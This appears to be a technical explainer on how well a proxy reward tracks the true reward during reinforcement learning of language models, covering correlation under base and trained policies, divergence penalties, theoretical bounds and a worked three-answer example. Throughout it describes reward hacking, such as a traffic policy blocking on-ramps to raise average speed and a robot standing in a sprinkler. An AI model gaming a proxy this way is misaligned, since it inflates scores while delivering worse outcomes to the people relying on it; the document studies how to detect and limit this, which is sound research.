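# Measuring how well a proxy reward tracks the true reward on the outputs of the policy being trained

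## Background: two rewards and a correlation that depends on the policy

Developers train language models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more common. The score nearly always stands in for another quality, such as how faithfully a summary conveys the original post, or whether a software project would want to keep a patch. Researchers call the score the *proxy reward* and the quality it stands in for the *true reward*. If training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, they call it reward hacking. Developers can check before training how strongly the two rewards correlate, but the correlation depends on the answers used to measure it. During training, the model being trained writes those answers, so the correlation may change as the model changes, even if both rewards are defined exactly as before.

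### How training against a proxy works

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning a language model is a *policy*: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. In one round of training, the program samples several answers to a prompt from the policy as it currently stands. It scores each answer, works out how far each score lies above or below the average for that prompt (the answer's *advantage*), and adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and the others less likely. Then it samples again, from the slightly altered model. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, approximate one such step by

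Δπ(y | x) ≈ η · π(y | x) · A(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, A is the advantage under the proxy reward, and η is a small step size. Real training updates weights that all answers share, so this is a simplification. It does bring out that the change in an answer's probability is proportional to the probability the answer already has. A very rare answer with an excellent score gains almost nothing at first, and then the gains compound.

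The score can come from several places. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had paid labellers pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, about 65,000 times. They trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices and used its output as the score in training. For code, the score is often the result of a test suite. Ye and Benton get the score from a language model with a grading prompt.

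The *base policy*, which some papers call the reference policy, is the model before any optimization against the proxy. It has usually already been fine-tuned on human-written examples, so it is not the same as the "base model" that comes straight out of pretraining. The *current policy* is the model at whatever point training has reached.

### Gold labels and what they cost

Developers cannot observe the true reward directly, so they collect *gold labels* as evidence of it. A gold label is one careful judgement of one output or one pair of outputs.

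In software, a test suite can grade a patch automatically, but a project's maintainers decide whether the patch belongs in it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, without telling them which patches were machine-written. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR corrected for the reviewers' inconsistency. That inconsistency was considerable, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written patches METR had mixed in, all of which the projects had previously accepted. These results don't mean that the agents had learned to exploit the tests, but they suggest how much a respectable proxy can differ from the judgement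 it replaces, and how noisy that judgement is.

Summaries are no easier to judge. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers who compared the same pairs of summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On one subset of the data, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and a majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, so a gain of five percentage points required three times as many judgements. The whole training set took thousands of labeller hours. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that good human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and he counts a six-week contract at about $500,000 among the smaller ones.

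Training directly on expert judgement would be the clean solution, but it requires too many judgements to be practical. Ye and Benton did it for two tasks, writing short stories and planning research experiments, with a stronger language model as the "expert". This took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. AI judgements cost far less than human ones, but Lambert still regards people as essential for establishing the ground truth.

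### Gold reward models and overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of measuring the true reward with a method that most later experiments copy. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, labelled pairs of answers with it, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Scoring an output only requires running this *gold reward model*, so they could track both rewards throughout optimization. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same set-up with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters.

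A gold reward model is still a learned model with its own faults. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, did not train a language model on their gold reward for comparison, because they found that it too could be hacked with enough optimization pressure. Results with gold reward models therefore show how well one model tracks a larger one, and it is an assumption that they also hold for human judgement.

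Overoptimization resembles overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data, but Lambert distinguishes the two. Overoptimization comes from optimizing too hard for an outside signal, and more prompts of the same kind would not fix that signal. It can also happen when the signal is not a learned model. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against a faulty automatic checker raised the proxy reward to 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

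### How far the policy has moved

Theory and practice both need a measure of the distance between the current policy π and the base policy π₀. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence):

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The KL divergence is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under the current policy than under the base policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Gao and colleagues also optimized without training, by drawing n answers from the base policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence of that procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

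Training often penalizes this distance. Stiennon and colleagues subtract β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the score of every summary, and the average of that term is β times the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues express the same idea as a constraint, maximizing the average proxy reward subject to a KL divergence of at most K.

The *chi-squared divergence* leaves out the logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − 1

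Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio of an output's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference policy, minus one, with the average taken over the current policy's outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that KL and chi-squared divergence differ in how they penalize an output that was rare and has become common. If d is the logarithm of the ratio, the KL penalty grows roughly linearly with d, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially.

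### Covariance, correlation and three answers

Write P for the proxy reward of an output and T for its true reward, and let E_π stand for the average over outputs sampled from policy π. The *covariance* of the two rewards is

Cov_π(P, T) = E_π[P · T] − E_π[P] · E_π[T]

and it is positive when outputs with an above-average proxy reward tend to have an above-average true reward. Its size depends on the units of both rewards. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes the units and gives the *Pearson correlation*, a number between −1 and 1:

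ρ_π = Cov_π(P, T) / ( sd_π(P) · sd_π(T) )

The subscript π is easy to drop and should stay. Every quantity in the formula is an average over what one particular policy writes.

One prompt with three possible answers is enough to show the effect. Answer A is useless and scores zero. Answer B is decent, and the proxy scores it accurately. Answer C is harmful, but the proxy overrates one of its features.

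| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability under base policy | Probability under optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

For the base policy, the mean proxy reward is 0.49 · 1 + 0.01 · 3 = 0.52 and the mean true reward is 0.49 · 1 − 0.01 · 1 = 0.48. The mean of their product is 0.49 · 1 + 0.01 · (−3) = 0.46. The covariance is 0.46 − 0.52 · 0.48, or about 0.21, and dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.73. The same steps give very different values for the optimized policy.

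| | Base policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 0.52 | 1.80 |
| Mean true reward | 0.48 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0.21 | −0.90 |
| Standard deviation of proxy reward | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| Standard deviation of true reward | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.73 | −0.85 |

Both columns use the same two reward functions and differ only in the policy. The base policy almost always answers A or B, and on those two answers the rewards are perfectly correlated. It answers C one time in a hundred, which is enough to lower the correlation to 0.73. The optimized policy answers B and C equally often, and the proxy reward ranks the worse of those two higher.

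The example also shows overoptimization. Suppose that partway through training the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The mean proxy reward has risen to 0.80 and the mean true reward to 0.60, so someone watching both would think training was going well. By the end of training, the mean proxy reward has more than doubled again, but the mean true reward has fallen to zero.

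The KL divergence between the optimized and the base policy is about 1.5 nats, roughly the same as from picking the best of eleven samples. The chi-squared divergence is 19.7, and nearly all of it comes from answer C. If the base policy gave C once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred, and the probability of B rose by the same amount, the KL divergence would be about 2.5 nats and the chi-squared divergence about 202.

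Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same reversal in a less artificial case than the three-answer example, a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Their proxy is average speed and their true reward is short commutes. Under ordinary human driving the two are correlated, because faster traffic gets people home sooner. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which raises the average by keeping the highway clear while the cars on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop for good on an on-ramp, so a sample of normal driving would have given little warning. Laidlaw and colleagues base their formal definition of reward hacking on this contrast. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a milder effect in language models, where the proxy reward model becomes less accurate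 as training goes on, and does so faster when it is smaller.

The correlation between the same two rewards is 0.73 under one policy and −0.85 under another, so a reported correlation means little unless we know which policy wrote the outputs. This raises the question of which policy to use for the measurement. Pearson's coefficient is also only one measure of agreement, and another might suit a score that only has to rank answers correctly. Finally, every true reward in the calculation requires a gold label, so we need to know how many labels are enough to distinguish a good proxy from a bad one.

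## Correlation under the base policy: what the theorems assume

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation under the base policy because designers have that policy's behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy. They build two definitions and a theorem on this observation. The theorem gives a lower bound on a trained policy's true reward, using only the base correlation, the increase in proxy reward and how far the policy has moved from the base policy.

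### What counts as a proxy and what counts as hacking

Definition 4.1 calls a proxy *r-correlated* with respect to a base policy if the proxy and the true reward have a Pearson correlation of r > 0 over state-action pairs sampled from that policy. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer, so r is the base correlation, pooled over prompts. For an agent that acts over many steps, the samples come from the policy's *occupancy measure*, which gives the share of discounted time the policy spends taking each action in each state.

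This definition does not limit how much the proxy and the true reward can differ on outputs the base policy never produces, and it limits the difference very little on outputs the policy rarely produces. Some earlier work assumed that the two rewards differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues found that realistic proxies violate that assumption, since the rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

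Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for an r-correlated proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if this happens to a policy that is optimal for it. The condition r > 0 excludes implausible proxies such as the true reward multiplied by −1, which would produce a terrible policy. The base policy is a natural threshold because a developer whose trained model falls below it would have done better not to train.

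In the three-answer example, the base policy has a mean true reward of 0.48 and the optimized policy has 0, so the optimized policy is hacking. The checkpoint partway through training has 0.60, so it is not hacking. A policy whose mean true reward peaked at 0.60 and then fell to 0.50 would be overoptimized but not hacking in this sense, because 0.50 is still above the base policy's 0.48. The proxy is hackable because the policy with the highest proxy reward always answers C and has a true reward of −1.

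A learned reward model that fits its training distribution well is a correlated proxy on that distribution, in the sense of Definition 4.1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove (Lemma A.8) that if the mean squared difference between the proxy and the true reward, over base-policy outputs, is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε.

### Theorem 5.1 and its proof

The theorem measures both rewards in base-policy standard deviations. Write g for the proxy gain, which is the rise in mean proxy reward from the base policy π₀ to the trained policy π, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under π₀. Write Δ for the same quantity computed with the true reward. Then

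Δ ≥ (1/r) · ( g − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀. The theorem requires that π never produce an output to which π₀ gives zero probability. Language models give every string some probability, so they meet this condition on paper, but an output that was nearly impossible under π₀ makes χ² enormous once it becomes common.

The proof is short. First, standardize both rewards under the base policy:

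p = (P − E_π₀[P]) / sd_π₀(P)  and  t = (T − E_π₀[T]) / sd_π₀(T)

Both rewards now have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's outputs, and their covariance there is r. Their means over the trained policy's outputs are g and Δ.

The next step uses the difference d = p − r·t, which under the base policy has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r². The correlation enters the argument only through this variance. If r were 1, d would be 0 on everything the base policy writes, so the proxy would match the true reward there.

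The third step asks how large the average of d can become when the policy changes. Since that average is 0 under π₀,

g − r·Δ = E_π[d] = Σ ( π(y) − π₀(y) ) · d(y)

We multiply and divide each term by √π₀(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of numbers is at most the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. Here one list has length √(1 − r²), and the other has length √( Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y) ), which equals √χ². So g − r·Δ is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and solving for Δ gives the theorem.

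For the optimized policy in the three-answer example, r is 0.73, χ² is about 19.7 and the proxy gain is 1.28 / 0.56, or 2.30 standard deviations. The penalty term is 3.04, so the theorem guarantees only that Δ is at least −1.02. The actual value of Δ is −0.48 / 0.52, or −0.92.

A weaker correlation lowers the largest possible guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². With that limit, by Lemma A.2 in the same paper, the guarantee is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². This multiplier is about 0.43 at r = 0.73 and is close to r/2 for weak proxies.

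### A sharper bound

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the opposite end. They fix a policy and look for the worst true reward it could face among all those that have correlation r with the proxy. Apart from a correction for the proxy, this worst-case reward falls in proportion to π(y)/π₀(y), so the outputs that training has multiplied most are the bad ones. Under that reward the policy's change gives the bound

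Δ ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

The geometry behind it is easier to follow than the optimization. Split the standardized true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder:

t = r·p + √(1 − r²) · e

Here e has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with p under the base policy. The first part contributes exactly r·g to the true change. For the second part, the policy's movement can be treated as a vector with squared length χ². The component along the proxy accounts for g² of this, and e has no component in that direction, so only the remaining χ² − g² can lower the true reward through e.

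Theorem 5.1 is looser because its residual d is uncorrelated with the true reward instead of the proxy. The same argument would allow subtracting Δ² from χ², but Δ is the unknown, and the proof leaves the term in. Nothing is lost when Δ is zero. As a result, for a positive proxy gain, both bounds turn positive at the same point, when

r² > 1 − g²/χ²

The sharper bound estimates the worst case more accurately, but it never certifies a policy that Theorem 5.1 fails to certify.

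For the optimized policy, the sharper bound gives 0.73 · 2.30 − 0.69 · 3.79 = −0.92, which equals the true change. With only three answers, a single direction remains after removing those of the mean and the proxy. The remainder e and the rest of the policy's movement must both lie along it, so only the worst case or the best case can occur. The worst case occurs here because e is lowest on answer C and training made C more common. With thousands of possible answers, the true change would usually fall between the two.

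### The on-policy correlation plays no part

Every quantity in these bounds except g and χ² is a property of the base policy. Computing the proxy gain g requires only proxy scores on the trained policy's outputs, and computing χ² requires only probabilities. Neither bound uses the correlation between the two rewards on the trained policy's outputs, so the penalty for moving away from the base policy is the same whether the proxy has stayed accurate or stopped working.

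The table evaluates both bounds for three policies that could follow from the same base policy. The second has given up answer C altogether.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | On-policy correlation | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | True change | Theorem 5.1 | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.65, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.29 | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | +0.23 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
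| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | −0.85 | 2.30 | 19.7 | −0.92 | −1.02 | −0.92 |

The first two policies have the same mean true reward, 0.60. On the first, the on-policy correlation is almost zero, but both theorems certify an improvement. On the second, the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward, but both theorems fail to certify an improvement. These results are compatible because the bounds describe the total change in true reward since the base policy, while the on-policy correlation describes how the two rewards are related on the current policy's outputs. A developer who wants to know whether the model is already worse than the base policy needs the bounds.

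### Why a high base correlation says little after a large movement

Training usually reports KL divergence, so it helps to translate. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. The average of a quantity is never smaller than the exponential of its average logarithm (Jensen's inequality), so

χ² ≥ exp(KL) − 1

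Suppose training has raised the proxy reward by 3 standard deviations. Substituting the smallest possible χ² into r² > 1 − g²/χ² shows how good the proxy must have been for either theorem to guarantee any improvement.

| KL divergence (nats) | Smallest possible chi-squared | Base correlation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 147 | 0.969 |
| 7 | 1,096 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.9998 |

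At 10 nats, the proxy and the true reward would have to be practically the same function on base-policy outputs. Noise in the gold labels lowers the measured correlation, so even a perfect proxy could hardly reach the required value when compared with human judgements. These figures are also the most favourable for each distance, because the KL divergence gives only a lower bound on χ². In the three-answer example, a KL divergence of 1.5 nats implies that χ² is at least 3.5, but the actual value is 19.7.

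A higher correlation under the base policy does not necessarily help, either. Suppose again that the base policy gives answer C once in a thousand times instead of once in a hundred. Because C lowers the correlation and is now rarer, the base correlation rises from 0.73 to 0.97. But C's rarity also raises χ² to 202, and the guarantee from Theorem 5.1 barely changes, from −1.02 to −1.00. In general, making a failure rarer under the base policy reduces its effect on r but increases its contribution to χ² if training makes the failure common.

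A negative bound doesn't mean that hacking will occur. Suppose we pick the best of 1,000 samples by proxy reward. For scores without ties, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n selection is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), here about 499. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the winner lies 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the theorems guarantee an improvement only for r above 0.989. But if the two rewards are jointly normal, e is independent of the proxy score, so the true reward rises on average by r · 3.24 standard deviations for any positive r, or 1.6 when r = 0.5. The theorems must also cover the case where high proxy scores come from answers like C, and the base correlation can be the same in both cases.

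One way to keep χ² small is to treat the current policy as the new base policy and measure r again, so that r becomes an on-policy correlation.

### When no policy can earn a guarantee

The bound can also fail to guarantee improvement when a policy stays close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show in Lemma A.3 that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a setting in which some policy improves on the base policy in both the proxy and the true reward, but Theorem 5.1 gives no policy a positive lower bound.

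Their construction for r = 0.5 has two prompts, the first of which comes up two-thirds of the time. On the first prompt, the model can give a good answer (proxy reward 1, true reward 1) or a bad one (proxy reward 0, true reward −1), and the base policy picks each half the time. On the second prompt, every answer gets a proxy reward of −1 and a true reward of 0. The correlation over base-policy outputs is 0.5.

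The proxy ranks the two answers correctly at the only prompt where there is a choice. A policy that always gives the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy reward by 0.41. The chi-squared divergence is 2/3, and the theorem gives a lower bound of −0.60. The bound stays negative for a smaller step in the same direction, because the gain and the penalty shrink at the same rate. The second prompt causes this by adding variation to the proxy that no policy can affect. Subtracting each prompt's average would make the correlation perfect.

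By contrast, Lemma A.4 shows that for every r there is a setting where the bound can be positive and maximizing it leads to a policy that is optimal for the true reward. Therefore, r alone does not determine whether safe improvement is possible.

Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the true reward is no lower than the base policy's, so it is weak if the base policy is poor. A corollary in the same paper gives a stronger guarantee when the base policy is already close to optimal. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, work on control problems where no high-performing reference policy exists. They use the poor reference policy they have as a contrast when collecting human preferences, and use those preferences to correct the proxy.

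### The experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definitions in five environments. Three of them simulate control problems:

- In the traffic simulator described earlier, the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In a pandemic simulator the policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions, and the base policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used.
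- In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes the policy doses insulin. The true reward is a measure of health risk, the proxy puts the price of insulin first, and the base policy imitates a conventional controller.

The fourth is a toy grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a learned reward model. Here the base policy is a fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter language model, the proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model serves as the true reward.

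For each environment, they plotted proxy reward against true reward twice, once for samples from the base policy and once for samples from a policy trained on the proxy alone. The two rewards correlate in all five base-policy plots. The correlation breaks down in the trained-policy plots, where the policies mostly reach situations with high proxy reward and low true reward that the base policy almost never visits. The trained-policy plots show the on-policy relation, which the theorem does not use.

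They then added penalties for leaving the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best setting of each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Best KL penalty | Best chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
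| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training ended below the base policy every time, so all five proxies were hackable in practice. With a well-chosen penalty, every policy beat the base policy. In the RLHF setting, the improvement was 0.57 points, compared with a loss of 7.21 without a penalty. The chi-squared penalty also gave more consistent results than the KL penalty in that setting. When a separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, while the KL runs won between 12% and 54%.

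Theorem 5.1 prescribes a penalty of λ · √χ² with λ = sd_π₀(P) · √(1 − r²), so a measured r would fix the strength. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, so their results don't test the theorem's numbers. In the four environments other than RLHF, the best chi-squared result came at λ equal to 0.2 standard deviations of the proxy. The formula gives that value for r = 0.98, but gives 0.71 standard deviations for r = 0.7. For the language model, they penalized the chi-squared divergence itself and not its square root, so the coefficients don't correspond to the theorem's λ. The coefficient had a large effect on the true reward, which was 16.94 at the best value, 0.0008, and 9.20 at a value ten times smaller, hardly better than with no penalty.

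Liu and colleagues object that nobody can tune by the true reward when it is unknown, which is the situation the method is meant for. They also found a weakness in the estimate of χ². In the control environments the training program cannot compute π(y)/π₀(y) directly, so it trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the ratio from that network's output. In the original code for the traffic simulator, the second network's loss stayed at about 1.4, the value for random guessing. In the original paper's glucose simulator results, the strongest chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. If r was positive, a policy that maximized the penalized objective could not have scored that low, so either the divergence estimate was inaccurate or the optimization did not reach the maximum.

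Training the second network properly raised the true reward in the pandemic and glucose simulators and lowered it in the other two. The sharper bound did not raise the true reward in every setting either. In the RLHF setting, Liu and colleagues obtained 16.32 with it and 16.51 with the earlier method, from a base of 15.97. The sharper bound did improve the worst case over all rewards with the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues had to assume r too, and picked values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose by searching for the best worst-case result, which itself depends on r. They say that neither method has a principled way to choose r. Among other options, they suggest collecting gold labels on a sample of base-policy outputs and computing the correlation.

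### Theories that ask for something else

Other theories of reward hacking make different assumptions, and some don't use correlation at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. The base and optimized policies in the three-answer example are two such policies, since the proxy ranks the optimized policy higher (1.80 against 0.52) and the true reward ranks the base policy higher (0.48 against 0).

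This definition is very strict. If the set of policies contains an open region, meaning that some policy can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, then two rewards that both distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order. In the three-answer example, the proxy would have to equal the true reward up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Proxies with base correlations of 0.9998 and 0.1 both fail this test.

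For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues state that there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when described by how often they visit each state and take each action. If they do, two rewards that both vary along the line must rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite order. The correction matters little in practice. Both versions address whether a reversal exists somewhere in the set, but neither indicates whether training will reach it or provides a way to measure how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

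*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) does use a correlation. It first removes differences between two rewards that cannot affect which policy is optimal, then computes the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect anticorrelation. It takes ρ over a *coverage distribution* of situations, which the researcher chooses and which need not come from any policy. In the three-answer example, using the base policy as the coverage distribution gives a distance of 0.37. Weighting the answers equally gives a correlation of −0.65 and a distance of 0.91, because answer C then gets a third of the weight. The paper also bounds the loss from optimizing the wrong reward in terms of this distance. The bound includes a factor for how much more often the optimal policies visit a situation than the coverage distribution does.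 This factor has the same role as χ² in Theorem 5.1.

A policy's *regret* is the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best achievable. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently small reward-model error on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error level, however small, some training distributions allow a reward model to meet it while a policy that is optimal for that reward model has high regret. Penalties that keep the policy near a reference policy do not remove the problem in general.

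The three-answer example shows how this fits with Lemma A.8. If the base policy gives answer C one time in a million, the proxy's mean squared error is 0.000016 and the base correlation is about 0.99997. The policy that maximizes the proxy still always answers C.

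## Correlation under the current policy: what it says about the next training step

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the current policy's outputs, which the base-policy bounds leave out, shows whether a little more of the same training will raise or lower the true reward. This relationship is exact for an idealized form of training, and the proof is short.

### Tilted policies

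A *tilted policy* multiplies the base probability of each answer by the exponential of its proxy reward times a strength s, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π_s(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s · P(y)) / Z(s),  where  Z(s) = Σ π₀(y) · exp(s · P(y))

The tilted policy is the same as the base policy at s = 0. As s grows, probability concentrates on the answers with the highest proxy reward. The tilted policy with s = 1/β exactly maximizes the KL-regularized training objective, which is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy.

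Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that a language model cannot sample from this optimum directly, because Z(s) is a sum over every possible answer. Training only approximates the optimum. Each prompt has its own Z(s), so tilting moves probability between answers to the same prompt and never between prompts.

### The covariance identity

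Take the logarithm of the tilted probability:

log π_s(y) = log π₀(y) + s · P(y) − log Z(s)

Now increase s slightly. The first term stays fixed and the second grows at the rate P(y). The third changes at the rate Z′(s)/Z(s), which works out to the mean proxy reward under the tilted policy, E_s[P]. So log π_s(y) changes at the rate P(y) − E_s[P], and the probability itself changes at the rate

dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) · ( P(y) − E_s[P] )

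The bracket is the answer's advantage. This is the approximate training step from Ye and Benton, taken in infinitely small increments.

The mean true reward is Σ π_s(y) · T(y), and only the probabilities depend on s. Its rate of change is therefore

d E_s[T]/ds = Σ T(y) · π_s(y) · ( P(y) − E_s[P] ) = E_s[P · T] − E_s[P] · E_s[T] = Cov_s(P, T)

Mean true reward rises as long as the two rewards have positive covariance on the current policy's outputs, and it stops rising when the covariance reaches zero. The correlation has the same sign as the covariance, so either can be used to tell whether mean true reward will rise. With many prompts, the rate of increase on each prompt equals the covariance within that prompt, and the overall rate is the average of these covariances.

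Replacing T with P shows that the mean proxy reward changes at a rate of Var_s(P), the variance of the proxy reward. A variance is never negative, so the mean proxy reward cannot fall along this path, even if the mean true reward does. The ratio of the true reward's rate to the proxy's, Cov_s(P, T)/Var_s(P), is the change in mean true reward per point gained in mean proxy reward. It equals the slope of the least-squares line of true reward against proxy reward for the current policy's outputs.

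*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the identity for a fixed decision rule and a tilted distribution of situations, and the algebra is the same for a tilted distribution of answers. The paper also applies the identity to the share of situations where the feedback is biased. That share grows whenever those situations have above-average proxy scores.

### The path in the three-answer example

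The table follows the three-answer example along its tilted policies.

| Strength s | Probabilities of A, B, C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.480 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.37, 0.60, 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.564 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 0.74 | 0.31, 0.63, 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.577 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.66, 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.556 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
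| 1.27 | 0.19, 0.65, 0.17 | 1.15 | 0.480 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.06, 0.44, 0.49 | 1.93 | −0.051 | −0.94 | −0.90 |

The true reward peaks at strength 0.74, where the correlation passes through zero. At that point the harmful answer C makes up only 6% of outputs. The decent answer B keeps becoming more common until the mean proxy reward reaches 1, at a strength of about 1.07, but the true reward starts falling before then because C's share grows faster.

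At tilt strengths between 0.74 and 1.27, the on-policy correlation is negative, but the tilted policy is still better than the base policy. The total change in true reward is the covariance added up along the whole path, so the policy becomes worse than the base policy only when the losses from negative covariance exceed the earlier gains. This happens at a strength of about 1.27, and only then does the policy count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A negative on-policy correlation is therefore a reason to stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it is not evidence that hacking in this sense has already occurred.

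The KL penalty coefficient β determines how far along the path the optimal policy lies. With β = 1.35, the optimum is at strength 0.74, which gives the highest true reward achievable by tilting with this proxy. With β = 0.5, the optimum is at strength 2, well into the range where reward hacking occurs.

### The current policy as the new base

If training has tilted the base policy with strength s and continues with an additional strength δ, the exponentials multiply and give the tilted policy of strength s + δ. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) generalizes this to exponential families, a large class of distributions in which such a reward only shifts a parameter. The rest of the path is the same whether we describe it from the base policy or from the current one, so the current policy can serve as the base policy in the theorems.

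With that change, r becomes the on-policy correlation, and all standard deviations refer to the current policy's outputs. For a small step δ, the new policy gives each answer about 1 + δ · (P(y) − E_s[P]) times its old probability. The chi-squared divergence of the step is the variance of that ratio, so

√χ² ≈ δ · sd_s(P)

By the covariance identity, the true reward rises by about δ · Cov_s(P, T). Dividing by the standard deviation of the true reward gives the gain in the units of the theorems:

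Δ ≈ δ · Cov_s(P, T) / sd_s(T) = r · δ · sd_s(P) ≈ r · √χ²

Training on the true reward itself for a small step of the same size would gain √χ² standard deviations, the most that any step of that size can gain. The on-policy correlation is the fraction of this maximum that the proxy achieves. In the example, the proxy achieves 29% of the maximum at strength 0.5, and at strength 1 each unit of movement lowers the true reward by about a third of a standard deviation.

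The approximation is good for small steps. Going from strength 0 to 0.1 moves the policy by √χ² = 0.057, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.042 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.039.

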